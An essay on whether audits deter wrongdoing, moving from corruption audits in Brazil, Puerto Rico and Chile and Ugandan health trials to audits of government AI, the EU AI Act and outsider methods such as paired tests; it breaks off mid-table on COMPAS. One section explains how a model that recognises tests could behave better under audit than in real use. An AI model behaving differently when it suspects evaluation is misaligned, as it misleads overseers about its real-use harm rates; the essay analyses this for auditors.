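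The study measures corruption by what auditors found, so mayors might have just learned to hide it better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that municipalities with an earlier audit had not switched to different kinds of corruption, and that auditors who returned to the same sectors did not find less there than in new ones. It therefore seems unlikely that corruption simply moved elsewhere, although no independent physical inspections were done to confirm this.

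In Puerto Rico, audits reduced corruption at first, but the effect faded. Audits of municipal governments there follow a schedule that mayors know in advance, and some reports come out shortly before an election and others shortly after. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compares these two groups of municipalities, which gives weaker evidence than a lottery would. Corruption was considerably lower where the report came out before the election, by about 67 percent according to Litschig and Zamboni's summary. In the next round of audits, corruption was no lower in those municipalities than in the others, even though their voters had re-elected more of their mayors. The paper concludes that the audits helped voters choose politicians who behaved well under scrutiny but were still corruptible.

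The two programmes also had opposite effects on neighbours. In Brazil, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption in municipalities with a local AM radio station, and with no clear change in those without one. For Puerto Rico, the draft paper *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023) estimates that corruption by mayors and vice mayors rose by 51 percent where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities were audited before the election. Other drafts give different figures, so the direction of this effect is more informative than its size.

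Audits had a lasting effect in Brazil but not in Puerto Rico. Differences in timing and consequences could explain this, although the two places differ in many other ways. Brazilian mayors could not predict when an audit would come, and prosecutors used the results. Puerto Rican mayors knew the date and faced consequences mainly from voters, so their incentive to be honest may have been strongest just before an election.

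Officials can also adapt to what auditors check. In *Distortion by Audit* (2023), Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found that audits in Chile led public bodies to hold fewer auctions. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions, and procurement officers regarded the consequences as severe. Avoiding auctions was therefore safer for the officers, even though it reduced competition between suppliers. In Brazil, open auctions were the less corrupt way to buy. Audits can therefore discourage good practice if it involves more items for auditors to check.

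### Two trials in Ugandan health centres

Grassroots monitoring looked much more promising in Uganda than it had in Indonesia. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports a randomised trial with 50 rural health centres, half of which received a monitoring programme. Local organisations gave villagers and staff a report card on their own health centre, with figures on drug supply and other matters, compared with other centres and national standards. The villagers and staff then met and agreed on a plan to improve the service and monitor progress.

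A year later, staff were absent less often, patients waited less, and the death rate among children under five was 33 percent lower than in the comparison communities. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) puts the one-year fall at 26 percent. Either figure would be remarkable for a programme of meetings and report cards. The same paper reports that child mortality was still 23 percent lower after more than four years.

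The report cards seem to have been essential. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues tested the same kind of meetings without them in another 25 communities and found no improvement in care or health. Villagers without report cards mostly asked higher authorities for more money and supplies, while those with them discussed absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which the health centre could address. The test without report cards was small, so it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths only if the fall was at least 40 percent. For several outcomes, however, the difference between the two programmes was too large to attribute to chance.

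Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the original data and reproduced the published results, but further checks weakened some of them. Vaccination rates were already higher in the treated communities before the programme began. For diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, 77 percent of children there had the right doses for their age, against 68 percent in the comparison group. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira compared changes over time, they found no measurable effect on vaccination.

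The mortality result also became less certain. The organisations that ran the programme had already been working in 64 percent of the treated communities and 48 percent of the untreated ones. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by about 15 percent, and it was no longer statistically significant. The original authors objected that random assignment makes such an adjustment unnecessary. But with only 50 communities, random assignment can easily leave the groups unequal, so the adjustment was reasonable and the mortality result was not very secure. The evidence that staff behaved better and more people used the health centres remained strong.

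*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) describes a larger trial, modelled as closely as possible on the original. It covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households, and again combined report cards, meetings and a joint plan. Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

After 20 months, the quality of treatment had improved by 0.07 of a standard deviation and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. Both are less than half of the 0.2 that researchers often treat as a small effect. Researchers detected no change in how many people used the centres, in health or in child mortality. Villagers didn't monitor the staff more either, and the trial was large enough to rule out more than a tiny increase.

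The staff apparently changed their behaviour without any pressure from villagers. The clearest improvement in care was that treated centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Staff may have ordered drugs on time, or they may have stolen fewer to sell privately. 88 percent of households named such theft as an important cause of poor service. The effect on treatment quality nearly doubled where local health officials attended the meetings. Their attendance was not random, so they may have gone to places that were improving anyway, but unlike the villagers they had authority to discipline staff.

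The 2009 trial's index of community monitoring had six parts. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira point out that staff could have put up four of them on their own initiative, including suggestion boxes and posters about patients' rights. The link between monitoring and better results still held when they used only the other two parts. The trial therefore still offers some evidence of real pressure from citizens, though less than its index suggests.

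### Why the results differ

Raffler and colleagues think the main reason is that Ugandan health had improved. *Does bottom-up accountability work?* (2019), their summary for VoxDev, reports that child mortality in Uganda halved between 2006 and 2016. Further gains may have needed more than punctual staff. They compare six trials of similar programmes, listed here from lowest to highest child mortality. The last four columns show whether each trial found a significant improvement.

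| Country and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | Citizen pressure | Use of services | Quality of treatment | Child mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
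| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Child mortality fell only in the two places where it had been highest, and more people used health services only in the three places with the highest initial rates of child mortality. The programmes may therefore have saved lives mainly by bringing sick people to a clinic, which is harder to do where more of them already go. Only the 2004 trial found that citizens put more pressure on staff.

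Six trials are too few to separate the effect of baseline health from everything else that differs between Sierra Leone and Indonesia. Raffler and colleagues also describe the Indian trial inconsistently, reporting an effect on child mortality in their introduction but not in their table. In their own trial, child mortality fell in the areas where it had been higher, which supports their explanation. But the results for use of services depend on how they define those areas. The 2019 summary reports no increase in the areas most like those of the earlier trial, while the 2026 article reports an increase in areas with above-median mortality.

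Chance probably explains part of the gap, as it may in the reanalysis of Olken's data. The 2004 trial included only 50 health centres, and its mortality finding was the one that proved fragile.

Olken thought villagers had come to meetings because they had a private stake in claiming their wages. Patients have a private stake in their own treatment, but that does not seem to have been enough here. They could not tell whether poor care came from lazy staff or missing supplies, and staff could always blame the supplies. Patients also had no way to punish anyone. Raffler and colleagues argue that people have little reason to monitor a service if nothing happens as a result of what they find.

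Monitors may do better when they can act on what they see. In six countries, Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated randomised trials in which communities monitored forests or water they shared. Most communities took up the monitoring, and use of the resource fell modestly. Much of this monitoring concerned what neighbours took, which a community can influence more easily than a government employee's conduct.

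### Who would an AI audit deter?

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. An audit can affect an AI system only by influencing the people who decide whether to test it, repair it or stop using it.

In an Indonesian village, a single team was responsible for the project. With an AI hiring tool, the developer and the employer can each blame the other for a biased result, much as Ugandan health workers could blame missing supplies. An auditor who can examine only the developer or only the employer may be unable to show who was at fault.

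Theft is also deliberate, whereas a hiring tool can be biased without anyone intending or knowing it. Avis and colleagues found that past audits reduced corruption in Brazil but had no measurable effect on mismanagement, so the threat of an audit may reduce dishonesty more than carelessness. The comparison with unintended bias is imperfect because mismanagement in their study meant procedural faults, which did not make legal action more likely. A law that punished companies for failing to look for bias would give them a reason to be careful. The analogy with theft is much closer when a company knows about a fault and conceals it.

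### Measuring the harm and proving it

Olken's engineers could measure theft unusually well by digging up gravel. Auditors of hiring tools can similarly use selection rates to measure differences between groups, if they know who applied and which group each applicant belonged to. Bad advice from a chatbot has no comparable unit of measurement. Someone has to judge each answer, and experts may disagree about which answers are harmful.

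The Brazilian contrast between procurement and clinics is probably the most useful result here. Audits worked where the law already required officials to keep records that could prove wrongdoing. AI systems could be well suited to such audits, since software can store every score and answer it produces. But the company usually controls these records. If it has deleted them or never kept them, an auditor looking into a hiring system, for example, has only the applicant's complaint and the employer's denial. A duty to keep records might therefore deter as much wrongdoing as a large increase in audits.

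The Chilean result suggests a risk in the way regulators define an audit. If they examine a simple scoring tool thoroughly but barely look at a manager who consults a chatbot about each applicant, some employers will switch to the chatbot. That could make hiring less consistent and harder to check.

### Wages, gravel and job applications

In Indonesian village road projects, inviting villagers to meetings seemed to reduce the theft of wages but not of gravel. A wrongly stopped welfare payment resembles an unpaid wage, because the loss falls on an individual who can easily notice it.

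Bias in hiring differs from both cases. A rejected applicant's loss is private and may be far larger than a few days' wages, but the bias is as hard to see as the missing gravel. The main obstacle is therefore likely to be a lack of information rather than free-riding. If a journalist or researcher published an employer's selection rates, some applicants would learn that they might have a claim and would have good reason to pursue it.

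The gravel comparison works better for harms that are hidden and thinly spread. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly worse answers in one language than in another. Each user loses a little, few can compare the two versions, and hardly anyone would spend a day proving the difference. Publishing it would inform users but wouldn't solve the free-rider problem, so someone with a salary or a public duty would probably have to do the monitoring.

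In the Ugandan trials, meetings without figures achieved little. Figures helped villagers in the original trial concentrate on things that staff could change, but villagers in the larger trial also received figures and put no more pressure on staff than before. An applicant who learns that an AI system is biased still needs a court, a regulator or a union that can do something about it.

The people who might monitor an AI system also differ from the villagers. Villagers could question the team that built the road at a meeting, whereas rejected job applicants are mostly strangers to one another and may not know that the employer used AI. Somebody would have to bring them together, and Olken's comment forms show that it matters who does. Like the neighbourhood heads, a company that picks which users to consult could end up hearing mainly from people who are likely to comment favourably.

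### Systems that change, and companies without voters

A finished road changes little for months, so an engineer can measure afterwards what the builders did. But a developer can replace the model inside a product overnight, and an employer can change the score applicants need to get an interview. After either change, the audit result may describe a system no longer in use. A company that knows the audit date can also run a more careful version until the auditors leave. The lasting effect in Brazil and the temporary one in Puerto Rico both support using audits that companies can't predict, although neither study isolated the effect of surprise.

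Being able to change an AI system is also an advantage. Each Indonesian road needed its own gravel, but a developer can correct a widely used hiring tool for every employer at once. One audit of such a tool could therefore do far more good than one audit of a road, which would justify spending much more on it.

Punishment carries over to AI least well. A welfare office that uses AI is in a fairly similar position to a village or municipal government, because it answers to politicians who answer to voters. A private developer does not answer to voters. Its customers could punish it, but the customer for a hiring tool is the employer, who may never notice the bias and does not bear the loss. When neither voters nor customers punish the developer, most of *F* has to come from regulators and courts, and it has to be large compared with what the company saves by doing nothing.

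A regulator could test some of this by copying the Brazilian design. It could choose a group of employers by lottery, warn them that they face a one-in-four chance of an audit, and a year later compare their selection rates with those of employers who got no warning. It would need the same data from both groups. If the warned employers persuaded a developer to correct its tool, other employers using the same tool would get the correction too, and the warning would wrongly appear to have had no effect. Olken avoided a similar problem by assigning audits to whole subdistricts. The regulator could similarly draw lots among developers, but there may be too few of them to detect anything except a very large effect.

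## How governments audit AI systems in use

A government can audit its own AI with existing powers, because audit offices have long had the right to examine public agencies. Auditing a private company's AI usually requires a new law. Two audit offices have examined public agencies' AI more than once. The Netherlands Court of Audit audits the national government and reports to parliament. The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audits the state's agencies and New York City.

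### Choosing which systems to audit

Auditors can work through an inventory of systems, pick those that seem riskiest, respond to complaints, or choose at random, as Brazil's audit agency does with municipalities.

For its first audit of individual algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit picked nine that were in use, each at a different organisation (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). It chose mainly by risk, looking for algorithms with a large impact on citizens and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, but it also wanted variety. One algorithm matched traffic fines to addresses, while others helped to award housing benefit or decide whether someone was medically fit to drive.

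This was a sensible choice for an office that could examine only nine systems, but nobody can infer from the results how many of the government's other algorithms would fail. Agencies whose systems look harmless also have little reason to expect an audit. Selecting systems at random would solve both problems, though some audits would go to trivial software. As a compromise, an office could select at random but give high-impact systems a higher chance of being chosen.

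Auditors can use complaints to guide their work only if people have somewhere to send them. New York City had no formal process for public concerns about its AI in August 2026, according to a statement by DiNapoli in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June 2026 and is supposed to set up such a process. City Hall had budgeted six positions for the office but announced little else about it.

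### When agencies write the list themselves

Auditors need to know which AI systems exist before they can choose among them by inventory, risk or lottery. A full list of AI systems is much harder to compile than a list of Brazil's municipalities, which its government already has, because an agency can buy a system, or a contractor can start using one, without anyone outside noticing.

New York State's AI policy was more than a year old when State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's auditors found that the state had no inventory of the AI systems the policy covered, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) published its first inventory on 30 December 2025. It listed only 19 tools, from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its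 own AI use* (2026). ITS had not independently checked the entries, and its director told legislators that the list was probably incomplete.

Reporters soon found gaps in the inventory. It left out the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 to detect fraud, and chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments. The state's homeland security division had listed Dataminr, an AI service that watches for threats. The State Police also use it, according to state contract records, but do not appear in the inventory.

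Agencies may have had legitimate reasons for some of these gaps. They had to report AI that directly affects the public, and they could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a tool that ranks permit applications or flags cases for investigation. Agencies could also ask ITS to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, and the state has not said how many did.

Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the DMV's omission. DiNapoli's auditors had already found that the department exempted its facial recognition system from AI oversight, although ITS thought the policy covered it, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The auditors recommended that the two agencies review the system together, but almost nine months later it was still missing from the public list.

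In the deterrence condition, the chance of inspection, *a*, is zero for any system that auditors don't know about. Suppose agencies run 100 AI systems and report 20 of them, and auditors examine 10 of those 20. Each reported system has a 50 percent chance of being audited. Doubling the number of audits would cover every reported system but still miss the other 80. When agencies report their own systems, those with the most to hide also have the strongest reason to leave systems off the list.

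The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations about their AI for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) and counted 433 systems, of which only 5 percent, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. Many of the 433 were experiments, but 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the register was missing more than four-fifths of the systems in regular use. The Dutch cabinet conceded in August 2025 that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

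Choosing systems by risk does not avoid the difficulty if agencies also rate their own risks. The Dutch organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems, and the Court concluded that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Van Noordt (2024), one of the Court's researchers, quotes an organisation that had given its systems provisional ratings and expected to change some of them once it did the actual classification.

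Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a much longer official inventory from US federal agencies, with 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Agencies have to consider whether a system could harm people's rights or safety, and the review has several stages, which probably helps. But agencies compile the inventory themselves, and a high count doesn't prove that it is complete.

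Auditors could compare the inventory with contract records, as the reporters in New York did. They could also search budgets and software licences. Agencies keep these for other reasons and would find it harder to leave them blank.

### What the auditors examine

The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote its own in 2021 after consulting many agencies. They cover governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls, such as limits on who can log in. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe how the auditors reach a verdict:

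1. They read the agency's documents, interview its staff and rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. A regular check for bias is one such control.
2. They rate the risk that remains as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means high risk, unless the context or some other safeguard justifies a lower rating.
3. They decide whether the agency's use of the algorithm meets the requirements.
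4. If it does not, they decide whether to record a formal shortcoming against the minister.

For example, an agency might never test its algorithm for bias but have an official review every refusal. The auditors would rate the agency's bias testing as ineffective, but might then lower their rating of the remaining risk to medium because of the official's reviews.

Three of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit met all the requirements. They were the ones for drivers' medical fitness, traffic fines, and checks on the regularity of benefit payments. Three others, including the one for housing benefit, fell short because of weak IT controls.

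The remaining three each had several faults. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had also outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

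DiNapoli's April 2025 audit focused more on the rules surrounding AI than on particular systems. It covered ITS's policy and four agencies and found that none of the four had regularly reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, but its contract with the supplier did not address reducing bias, even though bias could lead to needless investigations of some prisoners. DiNapoli (2025), in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*, adds that one agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition it used to confirm people's identities.

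An agency may not hold the records an auditor needs. New York's Office for the Aging gives older people AI companion devices, and officials told auditors that the supplier owned the performance data and the recordings of conversations. Some suppliers try to prohibit testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company that offered a law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. US federal agencies must ensure their contracts allow them to test AI used in high-stakes settings. Without such a rule, an agency can buy software under terms that prevent much of a later audit.

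### Who has to respond

The Dutch report went to both houses of parliament on the day it was published. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state secretary for digitisation acted at once and promised to work with the agencies on their shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less cooperative. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called their response particularly worrying and asked the responsible minister to step in. The audit carried no fine, so the pressure had to come from ministers and parliament.

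The Court has included AI in its annual audits since then, and in its latest round it examined iTrechter, a police profiling system. It described its findings in answers to written questions from members of parliament (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. They had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage. In 2022, the same police force was not checking its forecasting system for bias. For about half the iTrechter profiles that the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified the personal data they used. They had, however, given objective reasons for the characteristics in each profile, and a public prosecutor reviewed those reasons.

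Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen are more optimistic, writing that the audits made privacy a higher priority and greatly improved agencies' documentation. Both work for the Court, and they had no comparison group, so their evidence is much weaker than that from the Brazilian lotteries. Documentation is also the easiest thing for an agency to improve when it knows that auditors will ask for documents.

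New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office made three recommendations to New York City in 2023. A follow-up audit on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and agencies' risk assessments were still largely voluntary. The Comptroller has separately audited how the city enforces its hiring law.

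At the state level, ITS revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings. New York Focus reports that a June 2026 revision dropped a rule requiring certain agencies to assess risks jointly with ITS. Those agencies now do most of the risk assessment on their own.

### Findings about procedure and findings about harm

An audit can find faults in procedure, such as a missing rule, test or record, or it can find that people received wrong or unfair decisions, and ideally estimate how many. The Dutch and New York audits have mostly found faults in procedure. The Court found that the police did not check their forecasts for bias, which leaves open whether the forecasts were biased. Its answer about iTrechter leaves the same question open.

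The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Its *NY State Audit Warns of AI Oversight Risks in Agencies* (2025) classes coverage of DiNapoli's audit as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors found errors in the tools that the probation service uses to judge whether prisoners are likely to reoffend (DutchNews, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). An error in a risk score can lead directly to a wrong decision about a prisoner. To establish harm, someone would still have to find out which decisions the errors changed.

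Auditors have good reasons to start with procedure: they can examine policies and contracts without rerunning the algorithm, and there is no standard approach to bias that they can hold an agency to. Caputo argues that American administrative law also focused on procedure, long before AI. Courts and legislators lacked the expertise to judge whether an agency's technical decisions were correct, so they required agencies to keep records and give reasons, and reviewed those.

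Procedural findings also have some value. An agency that has never tested its voice recognition cannot know how many callers it wrongly turns away, and those callers will struggle to prove it happened. In Brazil, audits had their clearest effect where the law required records that could later prove misconduct. But an agency can often answer a procedural finding with more paperwork, and a good result can mislead. The algorithm for drivers' medical fitness met every requirement, but that doesn't show how many drivers it misjudged. The audits in Olken's experiment had the same weakness, since the official auditors mostly reported breaches of procedure and engineers had to measure the missing gravel.

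An audit office could get similar evidence about an algorithm from case files. It could draw a random sample of decisions, ask qualified officials to decide the cases again without seeing the algorithm's answer, and compare the error rates for different groups. This would be slow and expensive, and the officials would make mistakes too, but it would measure wrong decisions directly.

The auditors would also need to know how well the agency would do without the algorithm. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The Court cites this as a reason not to assume that switching off an algorithm is safe.

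### Inspecting companies under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives national authorities much stronger powers over companies. Inspections fall to market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks whether products on sale are safe. Under Article 74, they can demand full access to a high-risk AI system's documentation and to the data its developer used to train and test it, remotely if necessary. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. For sensitive uses such as policing, the inspector must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

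For now they have little to enforce against high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main duties. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, and the examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
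|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams |
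| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

At the end of 2026, an authority can act against an employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions. It cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties against the developer of a biased CV-sorting program, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply. When the duties start, authorities will probably face the selection problem that Dutch auditors found, because a developer first judges whether its own system is high-risk.

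### Government tests of advanced models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable AI models, often before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and for ways around a model's safeguards. Neither government body is a regulator. Developers give them access by agreement and face no fine from either if they refuse.

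The US began with voluntary commitments. Ho and colleagues recount that seven leading companies agreed in 2023 to test their models for risks to society and national security. President Biden then ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the riskiest models share their test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The US center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had by then set up a taskforce with other agencies to test models for national security risks. The EU has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act's rules.

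Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that governments should run some of these tests themselves. They compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive. They recommend that public bodies carry out the safety tests that require looking inside an advanced model, and that private auditors under public supervision check how its developer is run. Audit offices have so far done nearly the opposite with government AI. They have checked how agencies are run and left most technical tests to the agencies. The comparison covers who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work.

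### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model's behaviour can reveal harm more directly than reading an agency's policies. But a model produces its behaviour afresh each time, so it may behave well in a test that it recognises and differently in use, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive the auditors. Road inspections do not have this weakness. Indonesian village teams built better roads when they expected auditors, and villagers then used the same roads that the engineers had measured.

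Advanced models sometimes generate text that identifies their situation as a possible test. This is not misconduct in itself, because a model can do so and still behave as it otherwise would have.

The danger can be put in a short formula. Let *q* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *m* its rate of harmful behaviour when it does not suspect one, and *n* the rate when it does. The overall rate is

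*q* × *n* + (1 − *q*) × *m*.

Suppose a model never behaves harmfully in cases it classifies as likely tests, but does in 10 percent of all others. If it classifies 90 percent of test cases this way, auditors will see harmful behaviour in 1 percent of test cases. If it classifies only 5 percent of real cases this way, the rate in use will be 9.5 percent. Running the same test a thousand more times would measure the 1 percent rate more precisely but would not reveal the 9.5 percent rate.

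If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its behavior in an audit can differ from its behavior in real use. This gap would disappear if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings. Auditors therefore need to know whether the model can tell tests from real use, and a high rate of suspicion during tests does not show that it can. The problem mainly concerns chatbots and AI agents, since a simple scoring formula gives the same application the same score whoever submits it.

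Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic, or they can study records of what the system did for real users. These records include conversations that the system did not treat as possible tests. Officials can use the records only if the company has kept them and officials have a legal basis for reading users' conversations.

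## What outside watchdogs can detect, and how

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can send a system their own inputs, collect what it publishes, ask users to share what they saw, and request records from public agencies. They can rarely demand a company's logs, though insiders sometimes give them documents. The harms they can find depend largely on the method they use.

### Changing one detail at a time

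In a paired test, a researcher gives a system two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the results. To test a hiring tool, the researcher might submit the same résumé twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans. A single pair proves little, because many AI systems give slightly different answers to the same question. But a steady gap over thousands of pairs must come from the name, since nothing else differed. The effect is harder to isolate from an employer's selection rates, because real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications.

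In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned a gender and race to about 361,000 résumés and had language models score them. Women got higher scores than men with similar backgrounds, and Black men got lower ones. The gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the hiring task more realistic by adding details such as a company description and an instruction to be very selective. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent.

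The two studies used different models and materials, so both can be right. But an outsider who tests a model directly does not know which model, instructions or cut-off a particular employer uses, and these evidently affect the result. Sending fake applications to the employer avoids this problem, but recruiters waste time on people who don't exist, and they may notice near-identical résumés. The researcher also sees only who gets an interview, which may depend on a recruiter's judgement as well as the tool's score.

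Paired tests also find only bias based on attributes that the testers thought to vary. Even then, the cause can be unclear, since a name may suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race.

### How many tests an outsider needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 10 percent of one group and 8 percent of another, an impact ratio of 0.8. If a researcher sends separate applications for each group, the number needed per group is roughly

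*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With the rates above,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200.

A total of 6,400 applications would show only that the two rates differ. The ratio between them could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.94.

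An employer or regulator with the logs can count every applicant and selection. If 25,000 people from each group applied last year and the tool selected 2,500 from one and 2,000 from the other, the ratio of selection rates for that year was 0.8, with no sampling error. The count wouldn't show whether the tool or a difference in qualifications caused the gap, but investigators would know where to look.

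Pairing can considerably reduce the number of applications an outside researcher needs, because both applications in a pair have the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the tool gives both members of a pair the same result 96 percent of the time, favours the first group in 3 percent of pairs and favours the second in 1 percent. The gap is two percentage points, and about 780 pairs are enough to detect it. If results differ within pairs more often but the gap stays the same, the researcher needs more pairs.

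Rare failures are a different problem. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing no such answer in *n* queries is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs this to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

If a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 answers, a tester who sends 1,000 queries has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the chatbot answers 10 million questions a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

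The calculation holds only if the test queries resemble real ones and the tester recognises a dangerous answer. Someone who already suspects what triggers the failure may find it in a few dozen attempts, but those attempts wouldn't show how often ordinary users run into it.

### Test accounts, donated records and complaints

Some systems adapt to each user, so a researcher who sends isolated questions will miss part of their behaviour. Researchers can use automated test accounts to observe this adaptation. For example, a program might pose as a 13-year-old who lingers on videos about dieting, and record what the platform recommends. The researcher then compares the results with those from a second account that has a different stated age or different habits.

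The researcher controls what each account does, so comparing the accounts can show what causes a change in recommendations. But a script is a crude imitation of a teenager, and the platform may detect and block it. Even a successful test doesn't show how many real teenagers behave like the script.

Researchers can study real use if people donate their records, either by exporting their conversations or by installing a browser extension that copies what they see. This can reveal private outputs that no outsider could otherwise collect. But donors choose themselves, which can bias the sample. If a chatbot has given 1 percent of its users harmful advice, and those users are five times as likely as others to donate, they will make up almost 5 percent of donors. Donated records can also understate harm if people delete their most embarrassing conversations before sharing the rest.

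Complaints are often the cheapest evidence to collect. A charity or union that pools them can spot faults that many people report, including ones nobody had thought to test for. But complaints can't show how common a fault is, because they leave out the people who had no trouble. Two hundred complaints could mean a common fault in a service with 1,000 users but a very rare one in a service with 10 million.

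### What public records showed about COMPAS

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request records from public agencies. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records obtained under one of these laws to test COMPAS, a commercial program developed by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Few studies had tested such tools before then. A review of 19 of them found that most had only one or two American studies of their validity, often carried out by the tool's own developers.

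ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters linked people's risk scores to their criminal records. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

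The reporters then checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years, and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses their counts for the Black and white defendants they could follow for the full two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
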